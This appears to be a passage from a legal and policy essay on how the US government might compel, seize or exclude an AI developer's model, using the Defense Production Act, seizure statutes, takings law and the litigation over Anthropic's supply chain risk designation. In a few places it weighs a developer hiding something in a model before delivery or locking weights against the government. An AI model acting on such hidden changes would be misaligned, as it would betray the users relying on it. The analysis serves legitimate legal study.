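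If the judge refuses, the military keeps the model for the rest of the case. Six months is also about as long as the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude, so even an order that the courts eventually strike down could give it enough time to find a replacement. The developer would win too late to affect the operation that made it want to withdraw, but the ruling would help the next developer.

If a judge grants a restraining order against the government's order to keep supplying, the developer can cut off a hosted model within minutes. The government would then rush to an appeals court, and the developer's threat to withdraw, which had looked empty, would give it considerable bargaining power.

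### The threat of February 2026

Hegseth's threat against Anthropic went well beyond earlier uses of the Act on AI. In 2023 President Biden used Title VII, which lets the government collect information, to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Republicans criticised even that as overreach, and his order is no longer in force. The order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it did not require companies to supply a model.

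Rozenshtein, writing the day after the threat, thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. He also wrote that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour, and that the legal uncertainty might be the point. Baker had similarly observed that officials can sometimes get what they want in consultation because a power might be available. The threat failed against Anthropic, since Amodei refused two days later, but it may have worked better on companies that were still deciding what to sign.

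On February 27 Hegseth chose the supply chain risk designation instead of issuing an order under the Act. His reasons have to be inferred, but an order would have gained him little. Anthropic could not stop the classified copies of Claude and had offered to keep serving the military on the existing terms, and OpenAI's agreement of the same day gave the Pentagon another supplier. An order would also have led to a lawsuit, and if the Pentagon had lost, it could no longer have threatened anyone else with such an order.

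The two threats also weakened each other, because an order would have rested on the claim that the military needed Claude, and the designation on the claim that the military could not use Claude safely. Amodei called them contradictory in his February 26 statement, and Rozenshtein also found them difficult to reconcile.

A customer may need a supplier it distrusts until it can find another, and Hegseth's demand for up to six more months of service is consistent with that. But the Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might hide something in a model before delivery, and ordering the company to retrain Claude against its will would have given an angry supplier a good opportunity to do so.

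The designation would make a later order against Anthropic harder to defend. The company could argue that a product the Pentagon had formally called a risk cannot be necessary for the national defence. The government would reply that the Act leaves this decision to the President. That reply might be enough to justify an order to keep an existing model running during a transition, but it would be much less persuasive for an order to build a new one.

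### The Act's expiry and the bill to change it

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025.

Since then Congress has extended the Defense Production Act for months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that a law of November 2025 extended it to January 30, 2026. The annual defence law of December 2025 extended it to September 30, as the agency noted in a February 2026 update. A stopgap spending law then extended the Act to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed that law on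 September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

A longer extension depends on the next annual defence bill. In July the House voted 216 to 212 for a version that would renew the Act through 2031 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). The bill was stalled in the Senate at the time (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's draft. As of December 5, 2026, the Act's main powers were due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extended them again.

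A developer would be taking a considerable risk if it timed its withdrawal for a lapse. The government could not issue new orders under Title I, but it could still prosecute a company for disobeying one before the lapse. The immunity for companies that comply does not expire. The Commerce rules on rated orders also rest partly on other statutes, including the Selective Service Act. President George H. W. Bush delegated the powers under those statutes to Commerce in January 1991, during the earlier lapse, and the government could still use them for some military orders. Congress could also revive the Act within weeks, as it did in 2025.

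The main proposal for changing Title I is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. In June, Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding it to the defence bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Representative Gary Palmer offered a rival amendment that would have changed only the expiry date.

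H.R. 7688 may limit presidential powers less than supporters of such limits expect. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as confining Title I to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But the bill puts this condition in § 4511(b), which covers control of the civilian market. On the plain wording, the Pentagon could still place a rated order for its own use of a model without a declared emergency. Even if courts applied the condition to all of Title I, the government would only have to tie its order to one of the dozens of national emergencies usually in force.

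Other changes in the bill would affect an AI developer more directly. The bill deletes the words "or appropriate", so an order would have to be "necessary" for the national defence. This would help a developer a little, although the President would still decide what is necessary. The maximum fine would rise to $100,000. The bill would also let agencies waive or revise their regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If its definition of those technologies covers AI models, an agency could waive the grounds on which a developer can now refuse an order, including the one based on the developer's regular terms of sale.

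## Seizure of plants, and whether a model could be seized

If a developer disobeys an order to supply its model, the government could try to seize the model or the business that runs it. American presidents have made 71 seizures in labour disputes alone, most of them during or just after the Second World War. The companies were usually willing to sell to the military, but a strike had stopped their work or they had rejected a government ruling about their workers. These cases are therefore better evidence of how a seizure works than of how a President would treat a supplier with a moral objection.

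### Six seizures from 1917 to 1952

| Business | What led to the seizure | Legal authority | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Wartime congestion and a dispute over wages | A 1916 law on army spending | December 1917 to March 1920 | Congress provided for their return |
| Smith & Wesson, a gun maker | The company rejected a labour ruling | Disputed | September 1918 to early 1919 | The government returned the factory after the war |
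| North American Aviation | A strike | The President's general powers, and arguably a 1940 law on refused orders | About three weeks in June 1941 | Production recovered |
| S. A. Woods, a machinery maker | The company rejected a labour ruling | The President's general powers in a declared war | August 1942 to August 1945 | The war ended |
| Montgomery Ward, a retailer | The company rejected labour rulings | The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 | Two weeks in spring 1944, then December 1944 to October 1945 | The Army withdrew after the war |
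| Most of the steel industry | The threat of a strike | None, according to the Supreme Court | April 8 to June 2, 1952 | The companies won in court |

The railroads needed better coordination more than new operators. President Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of them. McAdoo made the companies share freight cars and terminals, and their own employees kept the trains running. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on what they had earned in the three years before the seizure.

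The War Department took over Smith & Wesson's factory because the company had refused to accept a National War Labor Board decision in favour of its workers. During the Second World War, Attorney General Francis Biddle argued that no statute had supported the seizure, because he wanted to show that presidents had an inherent power to seize. Justice Felix Frankfurter replied in a footnote to the 1952 steel case, which FindLaw reproduces, that the officers who took the factory had believed they were acting under a statute.

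Soldiers with fixed bayonets cleared away the pickets at North American Aviation's factory near Los Angeles, and the company's managers resumed making aircraft under an Army officer. Robert Jackson, who was Attorney General at the time and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the owners had practically consented to the seizure. The strike violated the union's agreement, and the factory contained government-owned machinery.

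S. A. Woods is a closer precedent for a developer whose leaders refuse to cooperate. The company was making munitions when it rejected a ruling on union membership. Its managers would not run the plant for the Army, so the Army brought in another company to run it. That company could learn to make the same munitions with the same machines.

Montgomery Ward resisted even harder. In April 1944 two soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office in Chicago. When the company defied the labour board again, the Army took over stores and warehouses in seven cities, and many managers there refused to help. The company also fought in court, arguing that the 1943 law covered factories and mines but not stores.

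Seizures over poor performance were less common. The Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because bad management had delayed its aircraft, and returned the company about a month later under new managers. Brewster had accepted the Navy's orders but could not fill them properly. Unlike Anthropic in 2026, none of these companies objected to how the military would use their products.

### The steel case

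In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. A few hours before it was to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government. Truman's order let the companies keep collecting income and paying dividends, so little changed inside the mills except that the government now had final authority over them.

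The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge ordered Sawyer to return the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day, so the government kept them until the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) on June 2. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Two statutes allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It had called one of them, the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Black would not extend a commander's authority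 in a theatre of war to steel mills at home.

All six justices in the majority wrote opinions, as Annenberg Classroom lists them, and three justices dissented. Courts now rely mostly on Jackson's opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him has a heavy burden of persuasion.
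2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The action is incompatible with what Congress wants. The President can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already laid down other ways to deal with such a crisis. A President who seized a model without following the existing statutes would face the same objection. The President might answer that Congress has never passed a law about seizing model weights, which would put the case in the second category. The developer could reply that Congress has set conditions for taking over suppliers' plants and let a broader power to requisition property expire. I think the developer has the better argument, but a judge worried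 about a war could use the second category to disagree.

Fighting abroad does not give the President authority to seize plants at home. Jackson was alarmed that a President might gain more power over the country's industries by sending troops to a foreign conflict on his own authority. Justice William Douglas did treat seizures made during military operations differently. An officer in a combat zone might therefore be able to commandeer a computer with a model on it, but that would not justify taking over a data centre in Virginia.

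A developer could also use the case to seek an injunction against an unauthorised seizure. The government had argued that the companies should settle for compensation, and that the public interest ruled out an injunction. The Court found that the damage to a going business would be hard to measure. Frankfurter added that a judge should not weigh the public interest again when Congress had already done so.

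But the government still had the mills for eight weeks. It lost their steel-making capacity when it returned them, whereas it could copy a model's weights in that time and keep the copy. A judge could order the government to delete every copy, but the developer would have no way to check a classified network for remaining copies.

### The seizure statutes that remain

In February 2026 US officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to run Anthropic's software even if the company did not agree, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). That sounds more like a seizure than an order to supply. But the Act's requisition title lapsed in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so the government would need another law to seize a supplier's business.

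The most detailed one is the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. § 3816), part of the Military Selective Service Act. It does not require a war. The process has four steps:

1. The President decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials". Congress must have authorised buying them exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear programme.
2. A government agency places an order with a company that can produce them, and tells the company that it is using this law.
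3. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the government notifies the armed services committees and waits until Congress has been in session for 60 days.
4. If the company refuses to give the order priority or does not fill it properly, the President may immediately take over "any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company and operate it to produce what the government needs.

The law also requires the President to consult a board that the government abolished in 1953. Later reorganisations transferred some of the board's functions, so its absence probably would not stop an order.

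The 60-day wait could give a developer useful extra time, because long congressional recesses do not count towards it. The law lets either house of Congress block the order during the wait, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house cannot veto executive action. A court would have to decide whether the waiting period still applies without the veto.

The Pentagon could avoid the wait with a smaller order, because the wait applies only to orders above $25 million. At the highest price in Anthropic's 2025 agreement, $200 million over two years, three months of service would cost exactly that amount. A series of three-month orders would look like evasion, but a single one might be enough to cover a military operation.

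The other main law, *Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. § 4882), descends from a 1916 statute and applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". The President may order products that a company usually makes or is capable of making, and may take immediate possession of its plant if it refuses. This power covers only plants that are equipped to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that are easy to convert to that work. The law sets no price limit or waiting period.

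A developer would argue that an undeclared conflict is not a "time of war". The government would answer that Congress did not write "declared war", and that an imminent war is enough anyway. Judges would probably be reluctant to tell a President that war was not imminent while American forces were fighting.

Under both laws, the government can seize a company's plant only if the company refuses an order or fails to carry it out, so a developer that complies under protest keeps its plant. If it refuses, the people responsible can go to prison for up to three years under either law, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

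Other statutes cover particular industries. The power that Wilson used to take over the railroads is now in 10 U.S.C. § 2644, a law on wartime transport. The Communications Act, at 47 U.S.C. § 606(d), lets the President take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. A data centre uses such facilities to receive prompts and send answers, but calling the model itself a communication facility would stretch the term.

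### Whether weights are an article, a plant or a facility

Rozenshtein observed that the Defense Production Act, which has its origins in steel mills and tank factories, is an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards. The seizure laws are even harder to apply, because § 3816 covers only "articles or materials" and § 4882 only "products or materials", while Congress has extended the Defense Production Act to services.

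On the ordinary meaning of those words, access to a model on the developer's servers is a service. A copy of the weights looks more like a product, but a court might decide it is not an article. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things, not digital files sent over the internet. The Pentagon could try to avoid this problem by ordering the weights on a disk. The developer would answer that it sells access to its model and has never sold disks, and § 3816 applies only if Congress has authorised the purchase.

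Weights are not a plant or a facility in any normal sense. But a data centre is a facility, and the government could argue that the data centre produces an article whenever it copies the weights. Seizing the data centre would let officials run the copying program, much as seizing a munitions plant lets them run the machines. This is probably the government's best reading of § 3816, but the government would have to persuade a judge that copying a file is "production".

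The Montgomery Ward case suggests how a judge might decide whether a model could be seized. The 1943 law covered plants, mines and facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining". The district judge thought that this left out a retailer, but in 1945 an appeals court read "production" broadly enough to include distributing goods. The Army gave the stores back before the Supreme Court could rule, and the Court set aside the appeals court's decision because the case was moot. The decision is therefore weak as a precedent, but it is good evidence that wartime judges may stretch a seizure law to cover a business that Congress did not obviously have in mind.

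Section 3816 also raises a problem of ownership, because it lets the President take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. If the developer rents its computers from Amazon, seizing the developer's property might yield only offices and laptops. Section 4882 is broader because it covers a company that operates a plant as well as one that owns it. The government could also send an order to the cloud provider, which holds the weights of many commercial models and has less reason to refuse.

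Both laws provide for rent, which implies Congress expected the government to give the plant back. Neither clearly lets the government keep a copy of the weights after returning the plant. But if a court treated the copies as goods the government had ordered and paid for, the government could keep them, just as it would keep munitions from a seized factory.

### What the government would need besides weights

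The government needs more than a file of weights to run a model. It needs the software that splits the model across many chips and feeds prompts through it, enough chips of a suitable type, and the decryption keys if the file is encrypted. It also needs the programs that connect the model to users' documents and check its answers, and people who can fix the system when it fails.

The Pentagon and its contractors already have most of these things for a model that runs on the department's own networks. A model that only its developer has run would take longer to put into use, because its serving software may depend on the company's own tools and the engineers who understand those tools may have left.

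Making the next model is much harder. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a leading lab for a few years, describes what a takeover might miss in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Labs have no fixed recipe for a better model. They depend on a small number of specialists, judgement under time pressure and some luck. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with very large pay packages and, in jhallard's view, still failed to regain a leading position.

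In a takeover imagined by the blogger jhallard, the government first gets a model without the refusals it dislikes, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, others have to take over their projects, and investors start to worry. Eventually the government controls a company that has fallen behind. jhallard invented this sequence to make a point, not as a forecast. It also assumes that employees would side with their company, when some might be eager to help in a war they supported. The Meta example is better evidence, because Meta had plenty of money and computers and its new researchers had come willingly.

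AI could reduce the government's dependence on staff. As jhallard notes, much of the daily work at a lab is writing software, and labs use their own models to do it. A government with a capable model could use it to maintain the serving software and perhaps to help train a replacement model. The government would still need people to choose the experiments and judge the results.

### Making engineers stay

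In the seizures that went smoothly, most workers wanted to work once the dispute ended. The government has limited means of keeping workers who want to leave. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and § 3816 leaves ordinary employment laws in force at a seized plant. The criminal penalties in § 3816 apply to the company and its officers, so an engineer who resigns commits no crime under that section.

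Wartime governments pressured workers. During the North American strike, the head of the draft told local boards to reconsider the exemptions of men who had stopped work. The War Labor Disputes Act later made it a crime to organise a strike at a seized plant, but it expressly protected individuals who quit. In May 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft railroad strikers into the Army. The House agreed by a large majority, but the Senate rejected it.

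A court might stop an organised walkout. The government seized the coal mines in 1946, and when the miners went on strike that autumn, a judge held their union in contempt and fined it $3.5 million. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding in 1947 but greatly reduced the fine. If employees of a seized AI company agreed to leave together in protest, the government could try to use that case against them. It would be much less likely to succeed against people who resigned separately and joined another company.

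The employees who stay might also do less than their best, which would be as hard to prove after a seizure as under an order to supply. For the same reason, an honest team could come under suspicion after an ordinary failure.

### Copies the government already holds

Whether a seizure is worth the trouble depends mainly on where the weights are.

| Where the weights are | What the government would have to take | What it would still lack |
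|---|---|---|
| In a working copy on its own network | Nothing | New versions and the developer's help |
| In a copy on its own network that needs a licence renewal | The developer's signing key, or a way round the lock | New versions and the developer's help |
| With a cloud provider | A copy, through an order to the provider | The developer's help, and possibly some software |
| Only with the developer | The weights, the serving software and some computers | Staff who know the system |
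| Nowhere yet, because the developer has not trained the model | Most of the company | A reliable way to make the researchers succeed |

The government can keep using a working copy without seizing anything, since its main legal risk is a claim for money under 28 U.S.C. § 1498. A seizure would make sense only if the government wanted more from the developer than that copy.

A signing key is tiny compared with the weights, but it may be harder to take. The developer can keep it inside a device that signs licences without revealing the key, and can require several employees to approve each signature. Officials who took the device would still need those employees' approval. They could ask a court to order the employees to cooperate, or have engineers try to break the lock on the government's copy of the model.

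If no one else has the weights, the developer could encrypt them before officials arrive. Deleting them would be far more drastic, because the company would lose its own product and its executives might face prosecution. Moving a copy abroad would not help much if the people who controlled it were still in the United States, where a judge could order them to bring it back.

### What the government would have to pay

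The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In the steel case, Douglas wrote that even a seizure lasting a week counted as a taking. He concluded that only Congress could authorise a seizure, because only Congress could pay for it. Congress has since set up a permanent fund for court judgments, so a company that wins compensation no longer needs a special appropriation to collect it. The fund does not give the President new power to seize property.

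Compensation can be very small. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), a company recovered $2,241.46 after the government had held its mine for more than five months during the Second World War. The award covered the part of the company's losses that came from a pay increase the government had ordered.

For a model, the first question is whether secret weights are property. The closest case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had given research data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency could use the data when considering competitors' applications, and could disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets were property under the Takings Clause, and that much of their value lay in the owner's ability to keep others from using them.

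But Monsanto could recover only where it had reasonably expected secrecy. From October 1972 to September 1978, the government promised by law to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise by using or disclosing the data could be a taking. Monsanto chose to submit later data knowing that the law allowed these uses, so it had no claim for that data as long as the agency followed the law.

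A developer's contract could therefore affect its compensation. The developer's claim is strong if the Pentagon promises to keep the weights confidential and then gives them to a competitor, but weak if the developer accepted a licence that allows the use in question. A developer that never gave the government its weights would be in a better position than Monsanto. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court refused to treat ordinary selling as a special benefit that the government may grant in return for property.

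The Court in *Monsanto* also held that an owner generally cannot get an injunction against an authorised taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. To stop a seizure rather than just be paid for it, a developer therefore has to show that the seizure is unauthorised, as the steel companies did. If § 3816 or § 4882 covers weights, the developer will probably get only compensation.

The amount the government owed would depend on whether the weights stayed secret. If they did, it might owe little more than the price of a licence. But suppose a competitor would pay $1 billion for a secret model and nothing for one that anybody could download. If the government's copy leaked, the developer would lose $1 billion. The developer would have to prove where the leak came from, which would be hard without access to the government's computers.

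### Whether seizure makes withdrawal worthless

A government that takes a model's weights by force still loses something. Some people nonetheless argue that a developer's threat to leave is empty because a determined government can always take the model. Even jhallard, who doubts that a takeover would work well, assumes the government would find some legal way to get what it wanted.

The hosted model in the earlier example is worth 20 units of usefulness a month, and the customer needs six months to replace it. If the developer cuts off the customer and the government doesn't seize the weights, the loss is at least 120 units. If the government seizes the weights and has them running after two months, it loses at least 40 units in that time. Over the next four months, the frozen copy falls further behind the best model, which adds 16 units to the loss if the gap grows by one unit a month.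 The total is at least 56 units, so the seizure recovers a little over half of the loss.

How much a seizure helps the government depends heavily on how long officials take to get the model running. If it takes a week, they avoid most of the loss, but if it takes five months, they might as well wait for the replacement. The government could prepare by keeping spare computers and learning to run the model itself while relations are still good. A developer can slow a seizure by withholding its serving software and keys from the customer, although a careful customer may then refuse to depend on the model.

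Seizure is least useful against a developer that withholds its next model. The government could take a finished model that the developer had not released, but it would need the researchers' willing help to build any later one.

A government's threat to seize a model also has to be believable. Since 1952, no President has taken over a company's plant to keep the military supplied. Doing so now would mean a major court case, and other technology companies might become more reluctant to let the government hold their models. A seizure would be most tempting if the only good model ran on its developer's own servers and the military could not fight without it.

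## Exclusion of a developer that refuses

A government that fears losing a model can exclude the developer first and so control the timing. A military that decides in March to remove a model by September can keep using it while it installs another, whereas it may have no replacement if the developer withdraws the model in the middle of an operation. Exclusion can also damage the developer's business with other customers, so a developer that refuses one contract term may lose much more than that contract.

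Secretary Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic. He used two laws that allow a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts.

### The two designation laws

Congress passed the law behind 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 because it worried that the global trade in information technology exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

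| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, so as to spy on it, deny its use or degrade it | "Any person" may sabotage an information technology product, add harmful functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to spy on it, deny its use or "otherwise manipulate" how it works |
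| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required by the statute | Before the decision, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| What the company loses | Supplying technology for sensitive national security systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
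| Court | A federal district court, in Anthropic's case | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". According to Lawfare, when Hegseth announced the designation, no court had interpreted either law, and no American company was known to have received such a label.

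Section 3252 does not let the Secretary forbid defence contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work, and the measures the appeals court described under § 4713 concern work for the agency itself.

### From the directive to the rehearing petition

President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have made Amazon choose between its military contracts and hosting Claude.

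The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, dated his four-page risk memorandum March 2. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. Michael emailed Amodei that morning about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

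The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under § 4713. The two courts disagreed from the start:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | Blocked the § 3252 designation while the case continued |
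| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, but sped up the case |
| August 27 | California district court | Set aside the § 3252 designation for good |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Received Anthropic's petition for a rehearing by the full court |

MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts because of the April decision, even though the California judge had blocked the other designation. Anthropic had to win both cases to get its Pentagon business back.

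Judge Rita Lin decided the California case in August, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memorandum had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252 and that the government should have heard the company before acting. The file did not show what less intrusive measures the department had considered. She rejected only a claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and claims against some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

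Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operations. The offer of exceptions was probably an attempt to be flexible, but it gave the Pentagon its best example of a supplier's veto, because under a flat ban Anthropic would have had no decision to make during an operation.

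Lin's ruling also covered measures beyond the designations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with the company. Amazon and other contractors therefore remained free to work with Anthropic outside their Pentagon contracts.

The full D.C. Circuit had not decided on the rehearing petition by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and full courts seldom agree to rehear anything. The § 4713 designation stays in force while the petition is pending.

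### Why the majority upheld the designation

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "any person" in the statute to cover an American company as well as a foreign spy, and they gave the verbs their dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

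On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls how the model works and does not allow some uses of it. The majority accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit also needed evidence of a real risk. It pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks for government users. It also cited the dispute over an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive's question about the operation raised "material doubts" about whether it would.

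This evidence is rather weak. In the best-known refusals, a public health agency was using the commercial model, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also assured the department that he did not object to the operation. But the majority thought judges should defer to the department's assessments of national security threats, and on that view the department did not have to prove that Claude would fail.

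Anthropic's main defence was its sworn statement that it could not shut down or change a deployed model. The majority acknowledged Anthropic's denial that it had any "kill switch", but answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would have to keep accepting new versions from a company it did not trust.

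At the hearing in May, Katsas told the lawyers to set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, because the government would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

The point about new versions answers Anthropic's defence well, since a company that cannot change the current copy can still change its replacement. But every developer trains its own new versions, and the department can reject one that refuses too much in testing. The department might therefore worry about AI suppliers in general, but it had singled out Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term and might do so again.

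The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Myerson's point about restraint applies here, because Anthropic had evidently not convinced the department that it would stop at two restrictions.

The law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He could have barred Claude from only the most sensitive systems, or let the contract expire. The majority accepted that he preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. If convenience is enough, the requirement will seldom protect a supplier.

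The judges were also lenient about notice. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with a designation on February 24, but he cited urgency to skip the formal notice and chance to respond that the law normally requires beforehand. The department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth declined to reverse the designation on June 3. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. An excluded developer may therefore lose its contracts and then wait three months for the official who excluded it to decide on its objections.

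The majority, Katsas and Rao, had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, whose definition is narrower. But the two courts reached opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same history. Lin thought the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The majority agreed that the criticism was protected speech, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

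A developer that refuses quietly would find it hard to make the argument that won in California, because it would have published no criticism for officials to punish. Refusing publicly also puts the developer's reputation at stake, which makes its threat to withdraw the model more believable. But the Pentagon treated the publicity as a sign of hostility, so speaking out may make a developer more likely both to be designated and to have a constitutional argument against the designation.

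### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have read § 4713 much as Lin read § 3252. The word "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious additions, and judges often interpret a general word by the words listed with it. Henderson concluded from the list and the law's history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked.

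The statute's text partly supports the majority. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 but "any person" in 2018, and it added to the list "extract data", which can be done without malice. Henderson's reading still fits the law's purpose better. When a company states its restrictions in a contract, the customer knows about them and, unlike a saboteur's customer, can refuse to buy because of them.

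Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. On that reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic repeats much of this in its petition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also complains that Hegseth justified skipping the notice in "a single conclusory sentence", and that an American company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations.

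In its petition, Anthropic accuses the department of changing its reason. The department first warned of interference with a running model, and only later said that its "true concern" was changes made before each new version went into use. This change makes the original reason look weak, but it does not refute the new one, since Anthropic admits that it can influence Claude before delivery. Anthropic's better argument is that training its own product is ordinary work for a developer, and that the department's reasoning would make every AI company a supply chain risk.

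### The bind between ability and exclusion

Under the September ruling, the government can exclude a developer as unreliable if the developer is able and willing to stop its model, but a developer that cannot stop its model has little to threaten the customer with. Anthropic swore in court that it could not carry out the strongest form of the threat, and the Pentagon excluded it anyway because Anthropic would train the next version.

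The formula for the threat can include this response. Let E be what it would cost the customer to expel the developer and bring in a replacement on its own timetable. The customer now has three choices:

1. It can obey the restriction and give up G, the gain from the forbidden use.
2. It can go ahead with the forbidden use and expect to lose P × L.
3. It can exclude the developer and lose E.

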